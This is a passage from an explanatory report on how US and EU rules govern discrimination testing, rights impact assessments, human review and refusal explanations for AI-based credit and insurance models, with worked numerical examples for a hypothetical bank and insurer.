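The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit on 29 October in the federal court in Massachusetts. They argue that credit discrimination persists, sometimes disguised in AI-based products, and that the CFPB has dropped a ban on policies with discriminatory effects and no legitimate business reason, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them. Federal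 agencies normally have sixty days after service to answer a complaint, so the CFPB may not reply before the end of the year. With suits in two courts, the rulings could conflict, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

### What the AI Act asks

EU law still has its own version of the effects test. Under the equal-treatment directives, a neutral rule that puts one sex or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also bars discrimination in consumer loans on more grounds, including age, religion and disability. But these laws do not generally require lenders to test their models in advance. A refused applicant has to bring a case, and sees only one decision out of thousands.

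The AI Act adds a requirement for banks to check their data for bias and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. Their technical documentation must also describe the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. These requirements apply from December 2027, subject to the exemption for older models. A bank that has never calculated an approval gap will then need to include some figure for potentially discriminatory impacts in its documentation.

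The Act does not name the adverse impact ratio or any other metric, and it sets no threshold, so the bank chooses which figure to use. One bank could report approval rates, while another could compare only applicants who would have repaid, as Alcarva's second measure does. The same model might look acceptable on only one of these measures. The delayed harmonised standards may narrow the choice.

The Act also does not expressly require a search for a less discriminatory alternative. Article 9 requires the bank to reduce risks to fundamental rights through design as far as is technically feasible, and an authority could read that as requiring the same search. Article 10 is limited to data sets, and a bank with representative, carefully corrected data can still produce a ratio of 0.70 through its choice of cut-off. That problem would have to be addressed under the risk-management duty in Article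 9.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

The example bank can test its European lending by sex and age with records it already holds. Testing by ethnic origin is harder because the General Data Protection Regulation treats it as a special category of data, along with religion, health and several others, and generally forbids firms to use such data. In its original form, Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use this data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers had to restrict access, keep the data from third parties, delete it once they had corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

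Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July amendment, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it from providers of high-risk systems to deployers and to firms whose AI systems are not high-risk. The example bank is both a provider and a deployer, so its main gain is that it no longer has to work out which role it is in when it runs a test. A lender that buys its model from a vendor gains more, since it can now check the results on its own applicants. The European Commission had proposed loosening "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the EU's data-protection authorities and the member states objected. A bank should plan to meet the stricter standard and record why sex, age and postcode data were not enough.

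Even with a legal basis for using data on ethnic origin, a bank would have to ask applicants for it, and many would refuse or suspect that the answer affects the decision. Those who answer may not be representative. The American method of inferring ethnicity from surnames works poorly in countries such as France, whose census does not record ethnicity. A bank might survey a sample of applicants after the decision and have a separate team hold the answers, but a sample of a few hundred would detect only large gaps between groups. Many European banks will probably test for discrimination by sex and age but know little about discrimination by ethnic origin.

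### An old duty repeated or a lost one replaced

Before the AI Act, indirect discrimination was unlawful in Europe and careful lenders checked for it. The Act requires every lender with a high-risk model to check for it and keep a record, which an authority can ask to see before any customer complains. Among the existing rules, the EBA's loan origination guidelines come closest to this requirement, but they carry less legal force.

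The United States has removed a federal duty that Colorado's AI law does not replace. The duty of care in the law's 2024 version might have replaced it, but Governor Polis signed its repeal 22 days after the CFPB published its rule. The notices, corrections and reviews that Colorado adopted instead would not reveal that the bank refuses 58% of one group and 40% of another. Massachusetts acted against Earnest without an AI statute. In Colorado, the remaining protection for personal loans depends on the state's older discrimination statutes and on how its courts and attorney general apply them to unintended effects.

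By December 2027, or whenever the example bank next changes its model's design significantly, its analysts must have code that measures gaps between groups of European applicants. They could run the same code on Colorado applicants with perhaps a few days' work, but they would have to estimate which group each applicant belongs to. No federal regulator or AI law requires this test, and the bank's American lawyers may advise against it because it would create a document that a plaintiff could demand.

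## Testing insurance models for unfair discrimination

The code that compares the bank's approval rates would also run on the sister company's insurance files, with premiums in place of approvals. But a gap between groups means something different in insurance, because the law lets insurers charge more to people who are likely to claim more. An insurer that finds a gap has to work out how much of it reflects real differences in claims and how much comes from factors that stand in for race or another protected trait.

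### When a price difference is fair

American state laws against unfair discrimination let a life insurer charge a 50-year-old smoker more than a 50-year-old non-smoker. If the insurer charged both the same, non-smokers would find the policy poor value and leave. Average claims would rise, and the insurer would have to raise the price for the customers who stayed.

Other factors are harder to judge. Suppose people who rent their homes die younger than homeowners of the same age. This may be because renters tend to have low incomes and insecure work, which shorten lives regardless of ethnicity. Or it may be because more renters belong to an ethnic group with worse access to medical care, in which case a renter with excellent care pays extra just for being a renter. Renting predicts deaths in both cases, so the usual actuarial check, which tests only whether a factor predicts claims, cannot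 distinguish them.

An actuary can learn more by fitting the model again with group membership as an extra input. The more the weight on renting shrinks, the more renting was acting as a marker for the group rather than predicting deaths in its own right. Insurers can reply that the price was accurate on average either way, and that dropping renting from the model raises other customers' prices. But a price based openly on race could also be accurate on average, and many states still forbid it.

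The EU has stricter rules on pricing by sex. Life insurers in most American states charge men more than women because men die younger, but European insurers may not, even though the cost difference is real. Under guidance the European Commission issued after the 2011 judgment, they may still use factors that correlate with sex if those are risk factors in their own right, such as the size of a car's engine.

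### Colorado's law on outside data

Colorado was the first state to legislate on this problem, with Senate Bill 21-169. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), lists nine protected traits, including race, religion, sex and disability. The act forbids unfair discrimination based on these traits in any insurance practice. Under the insurance commissioner's rules, it also forbids the use of outside data, algorithms or predictive models that unfairly discriminate.

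According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the statute treats the use of data or a model as unfair discrimination if it correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people who have that trait. The outcome must also exceed the "reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer can therefore defend the part of a price gap that its claims data support. The test seems to allow a factor like renting in the second case above, because a marker for a group with higher claims still correlates with losses.

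The commissioner has so far written rules on governance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), in force since 15 October 2025, extended the 2023 rules for individual life insurance to private car insurance and health benefit plans. It applies to insurers that use outside data such as credit scores, purchasing habits, home ownership, education or court records. For car insurers, outside data also includes telematics, the driving data that a phone or a device in the car collects. An insurer that prices only on traditional factors, such as age and medical results, only needs an officer to sign a yearly statement that it uses no outside data.

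The sister company uses outside data in both its car and life insurance lines. Its board must oversee the models, and its staff must keep an inventory of every data source and model, with version numbers and explanations of material changes. An officer must attest to compliance in a yearly report of at most ten pages. The first car report was due on 1 July 2026, and the third life report on 1 December.

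The regulation is narrower than the statute because its testing duty covers only race, and it doesn't contain a test. Insurers must correct unfair discrimination that they detect through "quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", and the Division has been working on those requirements for more than three years. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2023) described a first draft for life underwriting, covering race and ethnicity. It would have required insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, compare approvals and premiums, and trace large gaps to particular data sources. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) links to a separate draft by the life insurers' trade association. When the Division extended the governance rules, Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation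 to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) still advised insurers to watch for forthcoming guidance on testing. The Division does not appear to have adopted a testing rule by early December 2026.

Until it does, an insurer can describe its committees and inventories in full, report no official test results, and still attest to compliance. Colorado's newer AI law does not change this, because it deems these insurers compliant.

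### New York's three steps

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter on the use of AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* notes that the letter applies to all insurers authorised to write insurance in the state, so it is not limited to particular lines. Under the letter, insurers should assess their models before use and regularly afterwards, in up to three steps.

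The insurer first checks whether its use of AI or outside data has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class. If it does, the insurer must find a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation or change its practice. Even with such an explanation, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. This search resembles the lender's search for an alternative model, and it is required even when claims data justify the difference in outcomes. Colorado's statute has no equivalent requirement.

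Alston & Bird (2024) calls the letter's assessment mandatory, while Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the letter as guidance that signals the department's enforcement priorities. The difference matters little in practice, because a circular letter interprets existing insurance law, and an insurer without a documented assessment would struggle to persuade the department that its prices comply with that law.

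### The commissioners' bulletin and evaluation tool

Most other states rely on the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin that each state can issue as its own. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI and notes that existing unfair discrimination laws apply to AI. It encourages testing for bias but does not prescribe a method. According to a lawyer's remark in the June minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), 25 states have adopted it.

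Since March 2026, twelve states, including Colorado, have been trying out a set of questionnaires for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Under the NAIC's August draft, insurers count their AI systems, describe their governance, give details of high-risk models and list the data behind them. An examiner can ask how the insurer tested each high-risk model for unfair discrimination and other problems, and when it last did so. The data form lists 25 types of data, from income to voice analysis, and insurers name the vendor that supplied each one.

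The draft covers generalised linear models such as logistic regression, which, according to the draft, can also cause unfair discrimination. American insurers therefore have less reason than European banks to argue about whether a simple model counts as AI. But each insurer sets its own criteria for "high-risk", and according to the draft, its questions on governance programmes create no new requirements. An examiner who learns that an insurer has never tested its models' results by race has useful information but has not necessarily found a violation.

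The published pilot results cover the questionnaires and don't describe the models. States moved at different speeds, some using the questionnaires in planned examinations and others in separate surveys. Participants wanted clearer definitions, especially of "materiality" and of the difference between a model and a system. A representative of the mutual insurers' association wanted a narrower scope, and a lawyer on the June panel had heard from companies that some questions for financial examinations seemed to be about consumer protection. The NAIC has published no figures on how many insurers test for racial gaps or how large those gaps are.

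In September the commissioners were expanding the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. They planned to consider a final version at their fall meeting. Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has since proposed going beyond the pilot's questions. Insurers there would need to test their underwriting and claims AI on an ongoing basis and have ways to halt unauthorised actions by AI, according to Rodriguez (2026), *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*.

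### Two standards in Europe

European insurers were already subject to equal-treatment law and to Solvency II, which requires capital, sound governance and good data. The Insurance Distribution Directive also requires them to treat customers honestly and fairly. None of these rules specifies a statistical test for a pricing model.

The AI Act's bias checks apply only to life and health insurance. In August 2025, the EU's insurance agency, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), published an opinion on the governance of AI systems that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems, without creating new duties. Under the opinion, insurers should assess how much harm each system could do and take proportionate measures on fairness, data, record-keeping,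 explanation, human oversight and security. EIOPA expects them to make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data and to monitor outcomes. It plans to look at how supervisors have responded in August 2027.

From December 2027, the same team of actuaries at the sister company could be building two similar models under different standards. For the life model, they must document a measure of discriminatory impact and complete a conformity assessment, unless the model is old enough to be exempt. For the motor model, they decide how much testing is proportionate, and their supervisor may disagree. The looser standard applies to motor insurance even though car owners must buy it by law and can't avoid an unfair price by going without, whereas life insurance is often optional.

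In Colorado, both models fall under the same regulation. The simplest solution for the company is to run the same bias tests on both models everywhere and apply the AI Act's formal steps, such as registration, only to the European life model. Running the tests takes little work once the code exists.

### An 8% gap in a life model

Suppose the sister company's life model in Colorado charges an average of $1,000 a year to the comparison group and $1,080 to a protected group for the same cover. Differences in smoking and health raise the protected group's average premium by 4% relative to the comparison group's. The rest of the gap comes from a lifestyle score that the insurer buys from a vendor. The model adds 20% to the premium of anyone with a low score, and 40% of the protected group have one, compared with 20% of the comparison group. The average surcharge is 8% for the protected group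 and 4% for the comparison group, which raises the protected group's relative premium by about 3.8% (1.08 / 1.04). Combined with the 4% from smoking and health, this produces the 8% gap (1.04 × 1.038 ≈ 1.08).

The insurer's actuaries then compare the surcharge with industry data on deaths. Among people of the same age, health and smoking status, those with low scores have claims only 5% higher. The vendor had measured the score's effect without allowing for smoking, so the model was charging smokers twice for the same risk. With a 5% surcharge, the total gap would be 1.04 × (1.02 / 1.01) − 1, or about 5%. Expected claims explain five of the eight percentage points, and the other three, about $30 a year per person, have no basis in cost.

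This split assumes that the insurer's other costs rise in step with claims, as a commission does if it is a percentage of the premium. If $400 of the $1,000 premium were a fixed cost per policy, claims that are 5% higher would justify a 5% increase on only the remaining $600, or $30. The insurer would then have to explain five points instead of three.

| Rule | What it covers | Next step for the insurer |
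|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 21-169 and Regulation 10-1-1 | Life, car and health insurers using outside data | Document the model and the score; the regulation's duty to correct depends on a test not yet adopted |
| New York's circular letter | Underwriting and pricing by New York insurers | Remove the three points, then search for a less discriminatory way to price the other five |
| NAIC bulletin | Insurers in states that adopted it | Follow its own AI programme and be ready to explain the result to an examiner |
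| AI Act | Life and health models in the EU | Record the gap, and reduce the risk to fundamental rights as far as technically feasible |
| EIOPA's opinion | AI outside the high-risk list, such as motor pricing | Take steps in proportion to the harm, subject to the supervisor's view |

Colorado's general ban on unfair discrimination applies even without an official test, so the insurer should correct the surcharge now. The term "reasonable correlation" has no numerical limit, so the insurer's lawyers could argue that three points fall within it, but that argument would be weak because the actuaries know where the error came from.

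Under EU equal-treatment law, the insurer would have to defend all eight points as an appropriate and necessary way to price the risk. Claims data would support five of them. If the groups were men and women, the insurer would also have to show that each factor behind those five points is a true risk factor and not a substitute for sex.

Actuaries can easily get this calculation wrong by measuring expected claims with the model's own predictions. The model set the premiums from those predictions, so they will appear to explain all eight points. Actuaries can use actual deaths instead, but a count of n deaths has a relative standard error of about 1/√n. To tell a 5% difference from an 8% one, the insurer wants two standard errors to be no more than 3%. That takes about 4,400 deaths in the protected group, or 4.4 million policy-years at one death a year per thousand policies. Few insurers have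 that much experience with one group, so most would have to rely on pooled industry data that may not describe their own customers.

The test can also miss applicants who never get a policy. Many life insurers use a model to decide who can skip a medical examination. Suppose this model sends 30% of the protected group and 15% of the comparison group for an examination, and a third of those people give up. The insurer loses 10% of the protected group and 5% of the comparison group, and a comparison of premiums on issued policies leaves them out. The insurer should also compare the share of applicants in each group who complete the process.

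### Errors in guessing who belongs to a group

The 8% depends on estimates of applicants' race, because life insurers generally don't record it. Colorado's 2023 draft named Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, which adds first names to the method lenders use. In the lending example, surname and area gave an applicant a 37% chance of belonging to the protected group, or odds of 0.58 to 1. If their first name is three times as common in that group as in the comparison group, the odds rise to 1.75 to 1 and the probability to 64%.

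The calculation assumes that the names and the area are independent evidence within each group, which may not be true. It can misclassify someone who takes a spouse's surname, and the census list leaves out rare surnames. With the average weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the lending example, a measured gap of 8% would correspond to a true gap of nearly 14%, and the unexplained part would be about five points instead of three.

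Errors in assigning customers to groups can also inflate a gap, particularly where the insurer prices by location. Suppose the sister company's motor model charges $1,100 in one area and $1,000 in another, with 1,000 customers in each. The protected group makes up 60% of customers in the first area and 10% in the second. Its members pay an average of $1,086 and everyone else pays an average of $1,031, so the true gap is 5.3%. If an analyst uses addresses to assign each customer to the most likely group, everyone in the first area counts as protected and nobody in the second does, and the measured gap is 10%. Counting each customer as 0.6 or 0.1 of a member avoids the error here, but only because area alone affects the price.

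Insurers should choose at least two methods of estimating customers' race before they test a model for unfair discrimination. They should run the test with each method and check its estimates against a sample of customers who volunteer their race.

### Data that insurers buy from vendors

Testing only the insurer's own formula is not enough, as the lifestyle score in the life model shows. Suppose the insurer keeps its 20% surcharge for low scores, and the vendor rebuilds the score using new purchase data. The share of the protected group with a low score rises from 40% to 60%, while the comparison group stays at 20%. The average surcharge is now 12% for the protected group and 4% for the comparison group, so the gap due to the score doubles from 3.8% to 7.7%. The insurer has not changed its model, and a test from the previous year would still show the old gap.

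Colorado holds the insurer responsible for outside data and models, although a vendor may send documents directly to the Division. New York's letter likewise does not let insurers rely solely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate. Neither gives the insurer a way to obtain the vendor's records if the vendor refuses.

The commissioners have been trying to regulate vendors directly. In late 2025 an NAIC working group published a draft that would have data and model suppliers register with state insurance departments (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *NAIC Report*, 2025). The group was still discussing revisions in March 2026 (Silverstein, *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, 2026).

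For now, insurers depend on their contracts for the right to test a vendor's product and to receive notice of important updates. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told the NAIC in August that these rights can be much harder to obtain than controls the insurer can put in place itself. An insurer without these rights can still compare each new set of scores with the last one, group by group, before using the new scores to set prices.

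## Assessing effects on rights and providing human review

The discrimination tests start from a model's results, but the AI Act also requires lenders and life and health insurers to work out, before they first use a high-risk system, whom it could harm and what they would do about it. Article 27 sets out what this fundamental rights impact assessment must contain. Apart from the conformity assessment and registration, which mostly certify work done under other duties, this duty has the weakest counterpart in banking law. The European Banking Authority's mapping matched it only to the article of the Consumer Credit Directive that bans discrimination, which does not require a lender to look for harm before launch. If the AI Act adds anything for a well-run bank, it should therefore be through this assessment.

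### Who writes the assessment, and when

Article 27 requires an assessment of effects on rights from public bodies, private firms that provide public services such as healthcare, and any deployer of a system listed as high-risk for credit or for life and health insurance. A purely private lender therefore has this duty, while a private employer with a high-risk hiring tool usually does not. According to the recital on the high-risk list, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, life and health insurers are included because badly designed pricing can lead to financial exclusion and discrimination, with serious consequences for people's lives and health. The motor insurance model needs no such assessment.

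The duty applies from 2 December 2027, subject to the exemption for older models. The deployer must update the assessment whenever it considers part of it out of date. It may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, or rely on one by the system's provider. The example bank is its own provider, so its lending department could copy from the developers' risk file. But that file describes the model and may not mention the 10% cut-off or which refusals a loan officer checks.

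When a lender only buys scores, the credit agency counts as the deployer and would write the rights assessment without knowing each lender's cut-off.

Once the assessment is complete, the bank sends it to the market surveillance authority but does not need the authority's approval. Article 27 does not stop a bank from launching a model after finding a serious risk, or require it to publish anything.

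### What the assessment contains

The assessment has six parts, which Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act sets out in full. The bank describes the process in which it will use the model, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the use is likely to affect. It also identifies the specific risks of harm to those groups, describes the human oversight, and explains what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

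The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the AI Act, published a draft template and an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template's questions follow the order of Article 27. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the office is seeking deployers to test the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, so a bank that drafts its assessment now should keep the evidence separate from the form.

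The bank does not have to consult the people it might harm. Under the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), calls this involvement essential, and the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), criticises the article's minimal procedural safeguards. Both have a point, particularly about credit, because a debt adviser who meets the people a bank refused might describe harms that no one in the lending department has seen.

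### Building on the data-protection assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires an impact assessment for uses of personal data that are likely to pose a high risk to people, and the bank has one for its loan model. The new assessment was originally meant to "complement" this data-protection assessment. The July amendment, published by the Council of the EU (2026), lets the deployer refer to its relevant sections or copy them in. Catalonia's network of data protection officers has combined both assessments in one 64-page form, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*.

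Copying from a data-protection assessment works for the description of the process and the data, but less well for the risks. In theory the assessment covers all of a person's rights, but an analysis of past assessments found that firms paid limited attention to rights other than data protection, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. A bank can show that it collected data lawfully, stored it securely and deleted it on time, yet still refuse credit to people who should get it.

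That finding comes from *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an unofficial advice note for researchers who apply for EU funds. Its method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and never combines the ratings into one number. Banks are used to combining them. If the loan model poses a low risk to privacy, a low risk to data security and a high risk of discrimination, scoring these from 1 to 4 and averaging them gives 1.7. A risk committee would call that "medium" and probably take no action.

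### Overseeing a system and reviewing a decision

Human involvement can mean overseeing how the system behaves across thousands of cases or reviewing a single decision because the applicant objects.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the deployer must give the people it assigns to oversight the support they need. The Act requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification but has no such rule for loans, so the bank decides how many applications a person looks at.

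Human review begins only when someone complains, and few people do. If a bank refuses 2,000 people in a year, 3% of them ask for a review, and a third of those reviews succeed, 20 people get a loan. The other 1,980 refusals stand, including any caused by mistakes that the reviews corrected in other cases. But a supervisor who watches the totals will not discover that the credit bureau confused one applicant with a namesake. The bank needs to review individual cases and monitor the totals, and it should not count a review desk as oversight.

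### The rights to a human review

Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits basing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A fully automated life insurance decision that uses health data also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

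On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. Lenders had long assumed that Article 22 did not cover credit agencies, because the agency only supplies a score and the lender decides. Under that reading, the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

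The bank's case is slightly different because the bank both produces the score and makes the decision. Its automatic refusals clearly fall under Article 22. Where an officer signs off the refusal, the judgment suggests that it matters how much the officer relied on the score, though the court was not dealing with a single firm that did both. A signature alone is unlikely to take the refusal outside Article 22.

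The article may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) shows that member states were still negotiating that package of GDPR changes in February.

For consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive is now more useful to applicants. It applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid it by adding a loan officer to the process. Applicants can ask the bank to give an explanation, hear their view, and review both the assessment and the decision.

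Colorado's right to "meaningful human review" depends on what is commercially reasonable. A bank might argue that half an hour of an officer's time is unreasonable for a $500 loan, the size that people with few alternatives tend to want.

| Rule | When it applies | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems in use | Staff who can overrule or stop the system | Applicants cannot demand a review |
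| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Does not apply if a person has real influence |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | Review of the assessment and the decision | Excludes mortgages, most loans above 100,000 euros and all insurance |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse decisions that technology materially influenced | Meaningful human review | Only where commercially reasonable; many insurers deemed compliant |

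### What people do with a model's advice

All these rules assume that a person will notice the model's mistakes. The closest test of this for European lenders is an experiment by the Commission's research centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gave 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system. The decisions were simulated. A real officer might take more care with a real applicant, but would also have other applicants waiting.

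Seeing a risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 members of the public make simulated decisions, some of them about government home-improvement loans. Participants who saw a risk score became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Bank officers who see the score first may therefore approve fewer applications on review than they would if they read the file without having seen it.

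Field data from lending show little advantage for people over models. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a car lender in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned about 10% more profit than loans underwritten by people, and defaulted about 7% less. The algorithm's advantage was largest on risky and complicated loans, which banks usually send to a person. However, the study measures profit and default, and an officer who corrects an unfair refusal may improve neither.

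*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) examines American mortgages, where lenders get a recommendation from race-blind software before they decide. Differences in applicants' risk explained most of the gap in refusal rates between white and minority applicants. The remaining gap was one to two percentage points, and part of it probably reflected risk factors missing from the data. The people making the final decisions seem to have added little bias, but they did not remove the larger gap due to differences in risk.

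Some human reviewers improve on a model's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could overrule a risk score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better on both accuracy and fairness. Bail decisions differ from credit decisions, but the result suggests that a bank should measure each reviewer's performance and give the difficult files to those who improve on the model's decisions.

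In insurance, the best-known figures are for underwriters working without a model. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an insurer whose underwriters priced the same cases, and any two of them typically differed by 55%. An applicant who gets a human review may therefore receive a different price mainly because a different person assessed the case.

A bank can learn little from just the share of decisions that officers overrule. A rate of 1% could result from an excellent model or from inattentive officers. The bank also has to track the loans that officers approved against the model's advice and compare their defaults with the model's prediction.

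### Two assessments of the same loan model

Suppose the bank changes the design of its European loan model and plans to launch the new version in January 2028. The lending department could fill in the template in an afternoon from documents it already has, or it could first check how the model treats people with less than two years of credit history, most of whom are under 25 or new to the country.

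For that check, the bank looks at 400 such people whom it refused over the past two years and whose predicted default risk was 10% to 14%, averaging 12%. Credit bureau records, which the developers did not use in training, show that 300 of them borrowed elsewhere. The model predicts 36 defaults among the 300, but only 21 (7%) defaulted. The gap is about 2.7 standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 100 who found no other lender may be riskier, but 19% of them would have to default for the whole group to reach the bank's break-even rate of 10%.

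| Part of the assessment | Version that fills in the form | Version that changes the model's use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The model supports lending decisions. | The model refuses everyone above a 10% default risk, and until now no officer has seen those files. |
| Period and frequency | Continuous use from January 2028. | About 10,000 applications a year from January 2028. We will repeat this assessment if the cut-off changes, and by January 2029 in any case. |
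| People affected | Loan applicants. | Loan applicants, especially people with under two years of credit history. |
| Risks of harm | Possible bias. Risk low, because the model passed validation. | Wrongful refusal of people with short histories: 36 defaults predicted, 21 observed. About 200 people a year. Discrimination risk high, privacy risk low. |
| Human oversight | Trained staff oversee the model in line with the instructions for use. | An officer decides each of these 200 cases before seeing the score. The head of lending can suspend the model. |
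| If harm occurs | Customers can use the complaints procedure. | After a year we compare these loans' defaults with the prediction. If the model is still too high, we recalibrate it. Refusal letters explain how to get a review. |

The second version costs the bank money. At half an hour each, 200 files take 100 hours to review, or 4,000 euros if an officer's time costs 40 euros an hour. If the officers approved everyone and 7% defaulted, the loans would earn 18 euros each, or 3,600 euros in all, which is 400 euros less than the review would cost. A credit committee that considered only profit would have no reason to propose the change, and the existing validation rules would not require it. The AI Act adds a reason to make it, provided that someone at the bank looks for the evidence.

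The change might also fail, since the studies of human review suggest that officers may do no better than the model. The second version therefore hides the score from them and sets a date for checking the result. If they approve the wrong people, the bank will see this in its figures and can recalibrate the model instead.

A reader can tell the two apart by imagining another lender's name at the top. The first would still be true, but almost every row of the second would be wrong. Length is a poor guide, since a bank can write thirty pages about controls it already had. A useful assessment doesn't always lead to a change. A bank might run the same check, find 35 defaults against 36 predicted, and reasonably leave the process alone, but the assessment would still show the figures.

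The surest way to check whether the assessment changed the bank's lending procedure is to compare the procedure from before the assessment with the one in force afterwards. The market surveillance authority receives only the completed template, so it would have to ask for both versions.

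## Explaining a refusal or a price to the person affected

The example bank describes in its refusal letters how to get a review, but an applicant who doesn't know why the bank refused her has little to tell the reviewer. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give their reasons without being asked. European lenders mostly explain on request, and Colorado's new law is mainly about the technology behind the decision.

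| Rule | When | What the firm must tell the person | In what detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Within 30 days of a complete application | The refusal and its main reasons, or the right to ask for them | Names of factors, usually no more than four |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | With the refusal, if the lender used a credit report | That it used the report, the credit score and the score's key factors | Up to four factors, or five if credit inquiries are one |
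| GDPR, Article 15 | On request, normally within a month | How the firm used her data in an automated decision | Enough to understand and challenge the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Refusal without delay; explanation on request | With the refusal, that the assessment was automated and how to contest it; on request, an explanation of the assessment | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
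| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, with no stated deadline | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Within 30 days of the decision | The decision, the technology's role, and how to learn more and use her rights | Plain language, but no list of reasons |

### American refusal notices

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, gives the details of the American duty. A lender must give its principal reasons, and the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not drop a principal factor because it looks strange, so if its model penalises the age of an applicant's car, it has to write "age of automobile".

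A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This does little harm when the problem is obvious. But a gradient-boosted model might penalise people both for using nearly all of their credit limit and for never using it, and an applicant who reads "card use" can't tell which applies to her.

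The reasons given to a refused applicant must come from the stage at which she was refused. If her score was too low, they must come from the factors in the score. If she passed the score and a loan officer then refused her, they must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. So a bank that has officers decide some applications needs a record of each officer's reasons and can't reuse the list its software produced.

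The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second list, the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2011), lenders must disclose these factors along with the score they used. The factors explain the credit bureau's score, while the Regulation B reasons explain the bank's decision. An applicant could learn that a short credit history lowered her bureau score and that the bank refused her because of her income. Under the CFPB's commentary, sending the key factors does not satisfy the bank's duty to give its own reasons.

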